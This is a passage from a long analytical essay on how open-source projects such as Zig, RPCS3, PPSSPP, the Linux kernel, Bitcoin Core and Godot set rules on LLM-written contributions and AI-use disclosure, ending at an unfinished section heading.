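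Rust, another programming language project, has the same difficulty. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that polished work no longer shows that its author made an effort or understood it. That supports Cro's view that a good first patch proves little, but it doesn't show that someone who submits an LLM-written patch is likely to leave. To find out, somebody would have to follow newcomers who submit LLM-written patches and newcomers who write their own for about a year, at a project that accepts both. Zig can't do that while it bans LLM-written patches.

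### Are there enough other newcomers?

A long queue suggests that Zig can be selective. The project still attracts many contributors under the ban. Its *0.17.0 Release Notes*, from October 2026, credit 206 people with 925 changes over five months.

These figures include the core team, however, and don't show how many of the 206 were new, how many will return, or how many people would have contributed without the ban. Some of the 200 waiting pull requests may come from regular contributors and others may be poor, so the total doesn't measure how many promising newcomers are waiting.

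The worked example also leaves out what happens if good patches wait in the queue so long that contributors lose interest, as Cro fears. Fewer of the people Zig wants would stay, and Zig needs more trusted reviewers. Turning away a capable LLM user saves time this month but may leave Zig with one fewer reviewer in two years.

### Does the ban only keep out honest people?

In *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a discussion on Ziggit, one participant called the ban misguided because there is "literally no way to enforce it". A skilled programmer can use an LLM and submit code that shows no sign of it. Cro wrote in his article that people who object that LLM use is undetectable have "completely missed the point".

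His reply makes sense for a contributor whose LLM use really is undetectable. If she understands her patch, answers the reviewers' questions and is still contributing two years later, Zig has won its bet on her, and her hidden LLM use hasn't harmed the project. The maintainers only need a reason to stop spending time on the people they do suspect.

The forum participant who made the original objection still wasn't convinced. He thought a contributor either respects the maintainers' time or doesn't, whatever tools they use. Cro replied that maintainers can't tell which kind of contributor they have when someone's first pull request arrives, so they have to use the clues available. The participant said reviewers might then become suspicious of punctuation, thorough tests and articulate comments, which "seems exhausting".

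Kelley is confident that he can usually recognise LLM-assisted pull requests. In a remark that Willison quotes, he admits that the team probably missed some, but compares people used to agentic coding to smokers, who don't notice a smell that is obvious to everyone else. His confidence doesn't establish that maintainers can reliably recognise AI code.

Cro doesn't address the people who obey the ban. Another participant in the discussion of Bun's fork defended the ban by saying that most competent developers would respect it, and named Hashimoto and Jarred Sumner, Bun's founder. But this is also the ban's main drawback, because skilled, honest LLM users stay away while people willing to lie still send patches.

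The ban could still be worthwhile. In the worked example, suppose ten careful and ten careless LLM users want to contribute. The careful ones read the rule and go elsewhere, so Zig loses 20 hours of expected gain, assuming it had time to help them. The careless ones hide their LLM use. Without a ban, helping them would produce a net loss of 70 hours. If the ban lets reviewers close each of their pull requests after one hour instead of ten, that loss falls to 10 hours, and the 60 hours saved outweigh the 20 lost.

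But most of the time reviewers save comes from closing bad pull requests quickly, which a project can do without a rule on AI. The ban helps mainly because it lets reviewers close a pull request without first showing that the code is bad.

### Should trusted contributors be exempt?

One forum participant proposed keeping the ban for most people but letting maintainers exempt anyone who had proved reliable and withdraw the exemption if that person misused AI. The participant thought that under a blanket ban, Zig would lose many experienced developers who use the tools responsibly.

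Earlier in the same discussion, Cro had responded to a related idea for an "invite tree", in which existing contributors vouch for new ones. He said it would reduce the number of pull requests, but the team would probably still have too many and still have reason to prioritize those made without LLMs. He also thought it would be a bad sign if Zig came to rely entirely on people the team already trusted.

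Those are good reasons not to let newcomers use LLMs, but they are weak arguments against the exemption. If a contributor has written good code for Zig for three years, the maintainers already know that she was worth their time and whether she understands her work. Under contributor poker, they have little reason to care if she now uses an LLM to write tests.

They may also prefer a single rule because it is simpler to enforce and because newcomers might resent an exception for insiders. Cro's worry that LLMs weaken people's understanding could apply to experienced contributors too. InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026) reports that Kelley thinks automated submissions lower code quality and weaken the social ties between people in open source. The objection about social ties would apply no matter how good a contributor's record was.

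In the discussion of Bun's fork, one participant suggested a rule based on trust alone. Maintainers would refuse large changes from strangers, whether or not they used AI, and accept bigger ones as a contributor's record grew. Someone replied that this was how a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) had got into Linux, apparently meaning the attack on the compression software XZ by a contributor who had first earned its maintainer's trust. Relying on a contributor's record can therefore fail, but banning LLMs wouldn't have stopped that attacker either.

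### How the rule became stricter

Cro wrote in April that Zig planned to adjust its policy as it learned more. By July the policy had become stricter, and some of the additions have little to do with contributor poker.

In April, Cro said on Ziggit that a mature engineer could explore a problem with an LLM without spoiling her own reasoning, but he objected to people presenting the output as an authority or as their own opinion. Under the July text, the engineer may not share the results of such a session even if she thinks them through and writes every word herself. The new wording rules out the kind of use Cro had found tolerable, but it is easier to apply because maintainers don't have to judge an engineer's maturity.

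The ban on using LLMs to find bugs is harder to explain. When maintainers review a first patch, they are investing in its author, but when they review a bug report, they mainly need to check whether something is broken. If the report includes a short program that crashes the compiler, they can run it without knowing anything about the sender. One Ziggit participant suggested accepting bugs found with an LLM if a human had reproduced them first. Zig has reason to fear a flood of reports, such as the 120 that one account sent QEMU within minutes, but limiting the number of reports would address that more directly.

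This part of the rule will probably harm Zig more as models improve. Mozilla used an AI model to find hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Zig's *Code of Conduct* makes no exception for security holes.

Zig is also unusually strict about using LLMs for translation. By contrast, Nelson, who first drafted the policy that five Rust teams adopted in August, counts translating messages into English with an LLM among the uses that respected Rust's community.

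*The Zig project is going nowhere* (blue, 2026), a critical article on the news site ByteCode.News, reports that the longer list was still in force in October. The article accepts that nobody wants to review garbage, but criticizes Zig for hardly distinguishing between submitting a thousand unreviewed lines and using an assistant to understand part of the compiler. This criticism describes the policy's wording fairly, but it doesn't answer Cro's claim that reviewers lack the time to make that distinction in each case.

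### What happened with Bun

Bun's developers sped up compilation fourfold in their own fork of Zig and cited the ban as their reason for keeping the changes there. A Zig core contributor then explained in *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times* that Zig wouldn't have wanted either improvement in that form, whether or not AI was involved.

The first improvement ran the compiler's semantic analysis, which works out what the names and types in a program mean, on several processor cores at once. In older versions of Zig, the result could depend on the order in which the compiler examined the parts of a program. On a single core the order was always the same, so users didn't notice. With several cores the order can vary, and a program that compiles on one attempt may fail on the next with a nonsensical error. Zig had changed its rules on types in version 0.16.0 to prevent this, but Bun's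 fork didn't include those changes.

The second improvement split up the work that Zig passes to LLVM, a compiler toolkit. The core contributor did not object to this in principle, but LLVM's speed limits how much it can help. Bun still took 20 seconds to compile, which Zig's developers consider far too long to wait after every edit.

Zig's developers had been working on a replacement for LLVM. The Zig compiler took two minutes to build with LLVM and 31 seconds with the replacement. Zig could also recompile only the parts of a program that had changed, which took less than 0.4 seconds after each small edit.

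Those timings are for Zig's own compiler, not Bun, and the replacement wasn't yet stable on ARM processors, the kind in current Macs. But an outside programmer later got similar results with Buz, a fork of the last version of Bun written in Zig. It recompiles in under a second after an edit, using current Zig with minor patches. Buz is far from ready for everyday use, but its speed suggests that Bun's developers could have gained more by updating to a newer Zig than by changing an old one.

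The ban didn't deprive Zig's users of the patch, because the project wouldn't have merged it anyway. Nor did the ban stop a Zig developer from studying the code and explaining its faults, but it would have blocked an LLM-written version that fixed them.

Bun then switched from Zig to Rust. heise's *AI Porting* reports that Sumner said on 5 May that an experimental Rust version would very likely be thrown away. He merged it nine days later. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude, working at once, translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices, this would have cost about $165,000.

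Sumner, who works at Anthropic, says he rewrote Bun in Rust because of memory bugs. Bun often used memory after releasing it, released it twice or failed to release it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the language automates much of the cleanup. Sumner doesn't mention the AI ban as a reason. He says Bun wouldn't have got this far without Zig and doesn't blame the language for the bugs. The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and the new version fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. Bun released it as version 1.4 in August, as Willison noted.

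Bun doesn't seem to have lost much compilation speed. In the Hacker News discussion *I work on Bun and this is my branch*, Sumner said the Rust version took about as long to compile as the Zig version did with Bun's faster compiler.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) rejects Sumner's explanation. He thinks the two projects separated because their values had diverged, and that Bun's developers could have removed the bugs by spending more time on them. He also asks why Sumner trusted Bun's tests to check a million lines of new code when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the old code. This is a good question, though Sumner also had other copies of Claude review every change.

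Neither of them says the ban drove Bun away, but it may have made leaving easier. A company that writes most of its code with AI can't send improvements to a project that refuses AI code, so it has to maintain its own fork of the compiler indefinitely or use a different language.

Bun had been donating $60,000 a year to the Zig Software Foundation, about 9% of the foundation's 2024 income. Kelley says the payments stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. He was relieved that the relationship had ended, partly because the purchase had brought Zig a surge of AI slop. The foundation has many donors, and Kelley told JetBrains that the foundation could refuse any one of them and survive.

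Hashimoto's pledge in June, worth $200,000 a year for two years, more than covers the loss. He says his opinions on AI don't fully match the foundation's, but he praises contributor poker and Zig's approach to its community. One donor's support can't show that the ban works, but the ban evidently hasn't alienated every heavy user of AI.

### Why Zig left GitHub

Zig moved its main repository from GitHub to Codeberg in late 2025. Kelley's main reason in *Zig 2026* is that Zig's automatic tests had stopped returning results on GitHub, and they worked again on Codeberg. Codeberg is also similar enough to GitHub to make the move easy. A German non-profit runs Codeberg, and Kelley expects non-profits to be more stable than companies that are always trying to increase next quarter's profits. Zig risked losing donations made through GitHub, but he says the foundation is doing fine.

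Another reason was that Zig's developers wanted to get away from GitHub's promotion of its AI features. InfoQ also reports that Kelley saw GitHub's incentives as misaligned with Zig's. GitHub sells an AI coding tool, so it has a commercial interest in the AI use that Zig forbids.

Moving to Codeberg didn't keep AI slop away, since the surge Kelley describes followed Anthropic's purchase of Bun in December 2025. But Codeberg may suit Zig's views better. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that Codeberg's members voted in July 2026 to bar "vibe-coded" projects. The move may not have solved the practical problem for good, because blue describes Codeberg as less proven than GitHub, with reliability problems of its own.

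## What did RPCS3 demand of its contributors?

RPCS3's developers asked for less than Zig's did. They let people use AI but expect contributors to understand every line they submit and to speak for themselves. If an agent opens a pull request, they also want to know what AI produced and what a person tested. The rules are four short paragraphs long and don't make clear whether a person may submit code that a model wrote.

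### Why one bad change can break many games

A PlayStation 3 game consists largely of instructions for the Cell, an unusual processor with one main core and eight smaller ones. A PC can't run those instructions, so RPCS3 translates them into ones it can. It does something similar with the commands a game sends to the console's graphics chip. *RPCS3 makes 80% of the PlayStation 3 library playable on PC* (Rob, 2026) reports that 2,855 of 3,568 games counted as playable by 21 October 2026, meaning that a player can finish them at a steady speed without serious bugs.

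All of those games depend on the same translation code. In October a contributor, Yahfz, fixed a fault in how RPCS3 stores textures, the images that cover surfaces in a game. That one change restored missing shadows in *Gran Turismo 5*, corrected the lighting in the mirrors and stopped car windows from flashing white. A mistake in the same code could presumably cause just as many problems, including in games its author has never played.

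Suppose a patch speeds up a common calculation but gives the wrong answer in a rare case, and a hypothetical 2% of the playable games, or 57, run into that case. The patch compiles and looks sensible. If the contributor tries five games at random, there is a 90% chance that all five work. If she tries 20, she will still miss the fault about two times in three. She also has to play an affected game long enough to reach the fault, and RPCS3 runs on Windows, Linux, macOS and FreeBSD. A contributor who knows why the old code was slower has a much better chance of finding the fault, because she knows which case to look for.

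### What the team complained about

According to PC Gamer's *'Please stop submitting AI slop code'*, most of the AI-written pull requests were apparently for the macOS version, so they fell mainly to the team's one Mac user. Current Macs need separate testing because code that handles memory correctly on Windows may fail on them. These Macs divide memory into 16-kilobyte blocks called pages, while PCs usually use 4-kilobyte ones. RPCS3's announcement of support for arm64, the processor family that includes Apple's, lists page size as a problem.

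The AI-written changes that the team later had to revert evidently looked good enough to pass review, since one of its members must have approved them.

The team's posts didn't identify the reverted pull requests or say how many there were. When a Slashdot reader asked for examples of the slop, another linked to two pull requests on RPCS3's GitHub page but didn't say whether the team had merged either. We therefore have only the team's word for the damage. Their account is plausible, since the number of pull requests that maintainers across GitHub marked as slop peaked the same month.

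### What the written rules require

The team put its rules in the README, the introductory page that people see when they open the project on GitHub. (Hora and colleagues didn't search READMEs, so a search like theirs would miss these rules.)

RPCS3 permits AI for research and for reverse engineering, which means examining compiled code to work out how the console or a game functions. For example, a contributor could ask a model what a stretch of PlayStation 3 code does. Contributors must "fully own and understand" whatever they submit. The section on AI doesn't mention copyright or licences, which are QEMU's main worry, although most of RPCS3's files are under the GPL. "Own" therefore presumably means taking responsibility for the code.

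RPCS3 required code, code comments and GitHub messages to come from the human contributor, "not an AI agent acting autonomously". This is milder than Zig's rule, since it doesn't forbid writing a comment in Spanish and having an LLM translate it.

If an AI agent or another automated tool opens a pull request, the description must state which parts are AI-generated and how a person tested or reviewed them. The maintainers may close a pull request without review if this disclosure is missing, though the contributor could presumably resubmit it with the disclosure.

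RPCS3 threatens to ban contributors from the repository for "repeated violations". The threat follows a complaint about untested AI-generated slop, so someone who keeps submitting untested code risks a ban even if they disclose that AI wrote it. It is less clear whether twice forgetting to disclose AI use also counts. People who are unsure about their work can ask the team before submitting it.

### May a person submit code that a model wrote?

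Suppose the player whose game froze when she unplugged her controller asks an AI model for a fix. She studies the six lines of code until she understands them, tests them on her Mac and opens the pull request herself.

The list of permitted uses doesn't include writing code, which suggests that she has broken the rules. But the rules don't expressly forbid AI-written code, and she meets the requirement to understand it. She may not have to disclose that she used a model, because the disclosure rule covers only pull requests "opened by AI agents or automated tools", and she opened this one herself.

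The team was clearer on X. PC Gamer quotes a reply in which it wrote, "We won't ban if disclosed," except for abuse such as sending in lots of random slop "to see what passes reviews". HotHardware quotes another post in which the team promised to ban people who "do not disclose AI usage while submitting code to us". Those posts cover any use of AI in a submission, whoever opens the pull request. TweakTown interpreted the written rules the same way, and the team probably meant that, but a contributor who reads only the README can't be sure.

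The rules on agents are also hard to reconcile. Code must come from a human, not an autonomous agent, yet an agent may apparently open a pull request if the description includes the disclosure. The two rules are consistent if a person directs the agent, checks its work and then lets it send the patch. On that reading, Neowin's headline, *RPCS3 says "learn to code" as it bans autonomous AI agents*, is fair.

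| What the contributor does | Written rules | Team's posts on X |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a model how a game works, then writes the fix herself | Allowed | Not clear whether she must disclose it |
| Submits a model's fix that she understands and has tested, and discloses it | Probably allowed | No ban |
| Does the same without disclosing it | Unclear | Threat of a ban |
| Lets an agent open the pull request without disclosure | Team may close it unreviewed | Threat of a ban |
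| Keeps submitting untested AI code, with disclosure | Ban | Ban possible, as abuse |

In its reply about not banning people who disclose AI use, the team added that programmers who understand a problem could write the same code without AI, and tend to use LLMs for repetitive refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). The team doesn't seem to mind that, but refactoring is also missing from the list of permitted uses, which covers only research and reverse engineering.

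### How the press reported it

Much of the coverage mixed the rules with the team's angrier posts on X. When the team wrote that it was "simply blocking" the "AI bros" who complained, it meant on social media. Blocking someone on X doesn't stop them from sending code on GitHub. Notebookcheck's *PS3 emulator RPCS3's team is asking AI vibe coders* joined sentences from the written rules to insults from X and presented them as a single quotation from the team's announcement. Readers could easily think the official guidelines contain swearing and a promise to block critics.

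Most outlets got the main point right. GamingOnLinux (2026) explained that the developers are "not actually against AI code", only against people submitting generated code that they don't understand or haven't tested. Techopedia's *Popular PlayStation 3 Emulator Devs Push Back On Low-Quality AI Code Submissions* also said there was no outright ban, although its summary added "development" to the permitted uses. Devtake later gave RPCS3 a "Hard no", which is wrong.

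### What the critics said

One critic accused the developers of using AI themselves, writing that they "just hide it better" because they "actually have real coding experience". Even if true, this is a weak objection, because the team was complaining about people who can't tell whether a model's output is right, and experience lets a programmer tell. The developers would be hypocritical only if they used AI in their own code without disclosing it while threatening to ban others for doing so, and the critic offered no evidence of that.

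Somebody else asked how the team could be sure it wasn't rejecting human-written code. According to Kotaku, the team replied that "you can't possibly handwrite" the kind of slop it had been seeing. That may be true of the worst submissions, but it can't be true of all of them, because the team merged some by mistake.

The developers also pointed out that RPCS3 "reached maturity with 70% playable games" years ago, before LLMs were in common use. They evidently didn't need AI to get that far, but that doesn't show whether AI could help with the remaining games, which were presumably harder. The number of playable games rose from 2,558 in January 2026 to 2,855 in October. Rob credits the latest gains to more accurate emulation of the processor, the graphics chip and Sony's motion controller, and doesn't mention AI. The rules clearly didn't stop progress, but the number might have risen by more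 or less without them.

PlayStation 5 emulators show what can happen when nearly everyone uses AI and few projects have rules. *PS5 emulation has gotten an AI turbocharge. So what now?* (Fenlon, 2026) describes very fast progress and "absolute chaos". By October, the emulator KytyPS5 had nearly 600 forks and another, SharpEmu, had more than 500. Fenlon notes that fork counts can mislead because people often fork a project just to prepare a pull request. But many users were asking Claude to speed up one game in their own copy, and a participant in the emulators' chat group complained that such large changes were "really hard to merge". Fenlon couldn't tell whether the work on individual games was improving the main emulators.

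SharpEmu improved quickly. Its lead developer reported accurate graphics in a game that had shown only a yellow screen a week or two earlier. But RPCS3 probably couldn't copy this approach. The PlayStation 5 has the same type of processor as a PC, so its emulators don't have to translate anything as strange as the Cell. They also have few working games to break, whereas a careless change to RPCS3 could break thousands.

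Some readers supported RPCS3 but disagreed about what should follow. On Slashdot, one argued that nobody should care where good code comes from, and another replied that somebody still has to maintain it and answer questions about it. RPCS3 requires contributors to understand their code, so they should be able to answer questions about it, but the project can't make them stay to maintain it.

A GamingOnLinux reader wanted GitHub accounts to carry a record of slop submitted to any project, and to be banned from opening pull requests after the third offence. Another objected that a maintainer could then damage someone's standing across all projects by falsely accusing them of using AI. A false accusation under RPCS3's own ban would do less damage, because the ban applies only to RPCS3.

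### PPSSPP's more permissive version

PPSSPP, an emulator for Sony's handheld PlayStation Portable, adopted its own version of the rules almost immediately. PPSSPP's *AI policy for development* (2026), dated 11 May, describes itself as a shortened and "slightly more permissive version of RPCS3's policy". Most of the wording is the same, but the developers made three changes that matter:

- They added "coding" to the permitted uses of AI.
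- They left out the paragraph about slop, including the threat to ban people for repeated violations.
- They promised to comment on a pull request if they close it for lack of disclosure.

Under the first change, the player with the frozen game could send a similar fix to PPSSPP and let a model write all six lines, as long as she understood them and took responsibility for them. She still might not have to disclose the model's use, because PPSSPP kept RPCS3's wording about pull requests that agents or automated tools open. It also kept the awkward combination of requiring code to come from a human while allowing an agent to open the pull request.

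PPSSPP's maintainers can still ban somebody without having threatened to, but contributors have less warning. Leaving the promised comment on each closed pull request will take the maintainers a little time, but it will tell a newcomer who didn't know about the disclosure rule what went wrong. Many senders in the Namur study got no explanation.

Neither project seems to have revised its rules since. RPCS3's README still has the wording that Time Extension's *Learn How To Code* quoted in May, and PPSSPP's page gives no date later than 11 May. RPCS3 has therefore not adopted PPSSPP's one-word answer on whether contributors may use AI for coding.

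## What must contributors disclose where AI code is allowed?

Projects that ask for disclosure most often want contributors to describe how they used AI, and many also ask for the tool's name. RPCS3's written rules clearly require disclosure only when an agent or another automated tool opens the pull request, but about half of all AI policies also require it from people. Projects haven't agreed on a common form. The Linux kernel's developers argued about theirs for much of 2026, and in October they decided to stop requiring disclosure in the permanent record of changes.

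### What a declaration is for

Reviewers want to know how closely to check a patch. In *You can contribute if you*, a study of 209 projects' policies, Robles and German (2026) agree with Nelson that a finished patch is no longer good evidence of effort. If the contributor says a model wrote it, the reviewer can check for invented functions and ask the contributor to explain the odd parts before spending hours on it.

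A declaration also makes it harder for a contributor to blame the tool for mistakes, because by stating that she used a model and checked its output, she takes responsibility for the checking. Many projects assign responsibility through a separate sign-off, so they don't strictly need a declaration for this.

The record matters most if legal trouble follows. In the example of the copied network driver, the project could find the model's other patches only if contributors had declared them. Hora and colleagues mention this as one argument for disclosure.

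### What a declaration looks like

Most policies that name a place for the declaration choose the pull request's description. The player whose emulator froze might write this one (an invented example):

> Claude Code found the cause of the freeze and drafted the fix. I rewrote two of the six lines, checked the rest and tested the result with two controllers on a Mac. I haven't tested it on Windows.

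The other common place is the commit message, the text that a developer attaches to a recorded change. There the declaration is usually a trailer, a labelled line at the end:

```
Keep the controller's state when it is unplugged

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana Pereira
```

The description is more useful to the reviewer, because the trailer leaves out the fact that nobody has tried the fix on Windows. The trailer lasts better, because Git, the program that most projects use to record changes, stores it with the code. Anyone with a copy of the project can list every tagged change in seconds. A pull request's description stays on GitHub or whichever site hosts the project. The developers of FreeCAD and of the file-sharing program Nextcloud ask for both.

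Hora and colleagues counted 122 items that policies tell contributors to disclose. Of these, 56 are descriptions of how the contributor used AI, and 40 are the tool's name. Only 16 are about how much of the work AI did, and nine are the model version.

A few projects take the opposite view. Python's policy calls disclosure "appreciated, while not required". The maintainers of Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tell contributors to remove any line that credits an LLM as co-author and to take ownership of the whole patch.

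### The Linux kernel's first rule

Developers of the kernel, the core of Linux, released their written rules on AI with Linux 7.0 in the spring of 2026. The developer who promised to write the rules had not committed to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the patch.

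Under the same document, contributors were expected to add a second trailer listing the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs. The document's example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Coccinelle and Sparse analyse kernel code. Contributors didn't have to list basic tools such as compilers and editors.

The developers disagreed about whether this trailer was compulsory. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wrote that "we now require disclosure" when he proposed adding a mention of the rule to the main guide to submitting patches, where he hoped a few more people would see it (Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*). But the rule says that contributions "should" include the trailer, and Hildenbrand (2026, *Re*) took this to mean that it was only nice to have.

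### Why the kernel stopped asking for the model's name

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". He complained that the kernel's history had begun to serve as free advertising for AI companies, and he saw no use for the model names. The short form would still warn reviewers to be careful. He preferred to drop disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group didn't bother with it.

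Some maintainers were already resisting. Kicinski (2026), in the reply *Re*, agreed about the advertising and had set up his software to strip the trailers automatically. Another developer, Ted Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) in the reply *Re*, objected that some developers may be testing unreleased models whose names aren't public, so they couldn't obey the rule.

The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement completely, partly because not everyone followed it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, answered, "Then let's move to get people to follow it." He didn't care about the advertising either. Koolstra (2026), in the reply *Re*, quotes him as saying that people could make up a name for the model, because he only wanted a signal that they had used one.

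A maintainer quoted in another *Re* from the same thread used the information to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. He needed to be able to read it when the patch arrived, but he didn't need a tag. Someone else suggested the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, because a contributor has room there to explain what the model did without cluttering the permanent history. The counter-argument was that a standard tag is much easier to search for than a vague paragraph.

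Hildenbrand thought the tag did little for reviewers. If a patch had no tag, he didn't know whether the contributor had used an LLM, and if it had one, he still didn't know how they had used it. The developer he was answering thought the tag was useful anyway, because it gives reviewers a reason to start a conversation with people who admit using an LLM, and a rule to point to when people misbehave. Both are right, since reviewers can use the tag to start asking questions even if they learn little about the patch from it.

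Konstantin Ryabitsev responded to Hildenbrand's complaint by saying he had set up his coding agent to write trailers such as "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which let the reviewer see what the model did without naming the model. He didn't ask for this to be added to the rule straight away.

On 22 July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, recirculated Brauner's short version. He was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and asked whether it would persuade maintainers to stop stripping the tags. The developers adopted it. By September, the Linux kernel documentation's *coding assistants* page gave the example "Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse", which names the analysis programs but not the model. The page also had a new procedure for AI assistants that look for bugs. They must first read all of the kernel's process documentation, not just the parts a keyword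 search finds.

### The October decision

The shorter trailer didn't last long. In October Sasha Levin proposed removing the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, supported him. The main reason, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), was that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes going into Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. A maintainer therefore couldn't conclude anything from a missing tag, as Hildenbrand had said. Laurent Pinchart replied that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them.

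Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) was slightly overstated. As of 16 October, several prominent maintainers supported the rule change, but nobody had merged it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, thought the change was certain to go ahead because key maintainers had already decided.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and that the discussion favoured putting this in the cover letter. The rule on human sign-offs also stays, so a person remains responsible. Under the October decision, reviewers still get the information, but the kernel loses the easily searchable record of AI use.

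LPAR objects to that loss because, when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether an LLM wrote the faulty code. This is a fair point, though the record was already poor if most AI-assisted changes had no tag. A determined person could still trace some patches through their cover letters, which remain in the mailing list's archive.

The post is much less convincing when it argues that the GPL will become unenforceable on Linux because US copyright doesn't protect AI output and nobody will know which parts a model wrote. The tag never identified which lines came from a model, and people wrote a huge amount of the kernel before LLMs existed. Their copyright in that code doesn't depend on how later contributors label their patches.

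### Bitcoin Core asks about ability instead

Bitcoin Core is the main software for running the Bitcoin network, so a mistake in it could cost people money. In *doc*, willcl-ark (2026) proposed an AI policy for the project on 26 May. The policy was adapted from the one for ripgrep, a text search program. The first draft welcomed AI as a coding tool, banned autonomous agents and required that a human understand the result.

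The developer mzumsande worried that this would attract the many clever, well-meaning Bitcoin users who can't program in C++, the language of most of the code. They would read the policy, study an LLM's output until they thought they understood it, and submit a patch they could never have written themselves. Some might improve with time, but meanwhile they would take up scarce reviewing time on security-critical software.

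This persuaded willcl-ark, who tightened the draft to bar contributors from submitting LLM-generated code unless they knew the programming language, understood the surrounding code and could have written the patch themselves. The last condition is stricter than RPCS3's demand that people understand what they submit, because someone may understand code they couldn't have written.

The draft had no general requirement to disclose AI-written code and required a label only when someone pasted AI output into a comment. A reviewer called ekzyis said that asking contributors about AI use had worked well at Stacker News, a discussion site, because developers there no longer had to guess and had reason to be wary later of anyone who hid it. But ekzyis had become tired of answering the question, found it debatable what counted as AI use, and wouldn't recommend the same rule for Bitcoin Core.

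Other developers doubted that any policy would help. One of them, kanzure, opposed it, arguing that people who send slop don't read documents. Another, janb84, complained about how much reviewing time the debate had wasted. By then willcl-ark had conceded that the text wouldn't change how agents or contributors behaved. It would mainly help moderators, who could point to it when they closed something.

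The draft also caused confusion about agents. Anthony Towns, who posts as ajtowns, expected to tell an agent to reproduce a fault, write a test and file a pull request on his own private copy, which the draft seemed to forbid. willcl-ark replied that the draft was aimed at work that an agent had chosen, done and submitted without a person. The draft's pull request was still open on 22 June, but Bitcoin Core has since adopted a policy. Hora and colleagues quote it as saying that pull requests "should not be opened or driven by autonomous agents", which is close to the wording willcl-ark suggested to Towns.

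### Godot's position between disclosure and a ban

Godot's developers announced that contributors may use AI only for menial jobs, such as code completion, and must disclose even this use in the pull request's discussion. Using autonomous agents or "vibe coding", in which a person lets a model write the program, already led to an automatic ban from the project's GitHub page.

Godot's announcement gives reasons similar to contributor poker, and adds that reviewers find it demoralising when feedback meant for a possible future maintainer goes to a model instead. Godot is less strict than Zig about language, and lets contributors post a machine translation if a human wrote the original.

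Contributors with three or fewer merged pull requests also need a maintainer's permission before adding a feature or substantially reorganising code, whether or not they use AI. Newcomers are supposed to begin with bug fixes and documentation, where they can learn the code and earn some trust.

Godot bans "substantial" pieces of AI-written code. Whether a piece is substantial depends on the amount and complexity of the code, the contributor's experience, the part of the engine it affects and the risk of merging it. The guideline treats changes of fewer than 15 lines as trivial "unless otherwise shown". Elsewhere it describes changes of "15 lines or less" as generally trivial, so only the second statement covers a change of exactly 15 lines.

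If a model wrote all six lines of the player's fix, the code counts as trivial by default under the guideline, not as substantial AI-written code. But the announcement requires humans to write all the code, and fixing a freeze is hardly menial, so a reviewer could reasonably decide either way. If somebody cut a 60-line AI-written feature into five patches of 12 lines, the maintainers could still treat it as substantial under the other criteria, because the code would be complex and risky.

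### How much AI use counts?

Few disclosure rules include a definition even as detailed as Godot's. Many use words like "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" and leave contributors to interpret them. Actual Budget, a personal finance program, asks people to "please say so" if AI generated a significant portion of their work. Hora and colleagues describe this as a requirement, while Robles and German class it as a recommendation.

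Other projects avoid the problem by asking for everything. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, requires disclosure of "all AI usage in any form". Read literally, that includes letting an editor complete a variable name, or asking a chatbot what an error message means and then writing the fix by hand. The kernel's rule exempted editors but didn't settle whether the AI inside an editor was exempt too. In another reply in the July thread, a developer asked where the threshold was and listed sample levels of assistance, starting with a patch that an LLM had produced from a single request.

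Some projects use a three-level scale for disclosure. They include PicoClaw, an AI assistant that its developers built largely with AI; Kornia, a computer vision library; and SHAP, which helps people explain the predictions of machine-learning models.

| Project | Most AI | Middle level | Least AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoClaw | AI wrote the code and the contributor checked it | AI wrote a draft and the contributor changed it significantly | The contributor led, with AI suggestions or no AI |
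| Kornia | An agent produced most of the code or pull request | AI helped, for example with autocomplete or drafts | No AI |
| SHAP | Claude wrote the solution independently | Claude wrote it under the user's direction | Claude gave guidance and the user wrote it |

The scales look alike but measure different things. Suppose a contributor tells Claude exactly which function to write and how it should work, then checks the 40 lines it returns. Her patch is at the top level for PicoClaw and Kornia because a model wrote the code, but at the middle level for SHAP because she directed the model. Autocomplete moves a patch up a level at Kornia, while PicoClaw keeps it at the lowest level with patches made without AI. SHAP's scale is part of a set of instructions for Claude, which keeps the record itself. This saves the contributor some work, but the project relies on the model to judge its own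 contribution.

Projects also have conflicting rules about trailers. RustPython asks for "Assisted-by" with the names of the tool and model, and forbids "Co-authored-by", which many coding agents add by default. Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, accepts "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or something similar. An agent's default trailer could therefore satisfy Kafka's rules but break those of RustPython and Requests.

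### Does honesty invite rejection?

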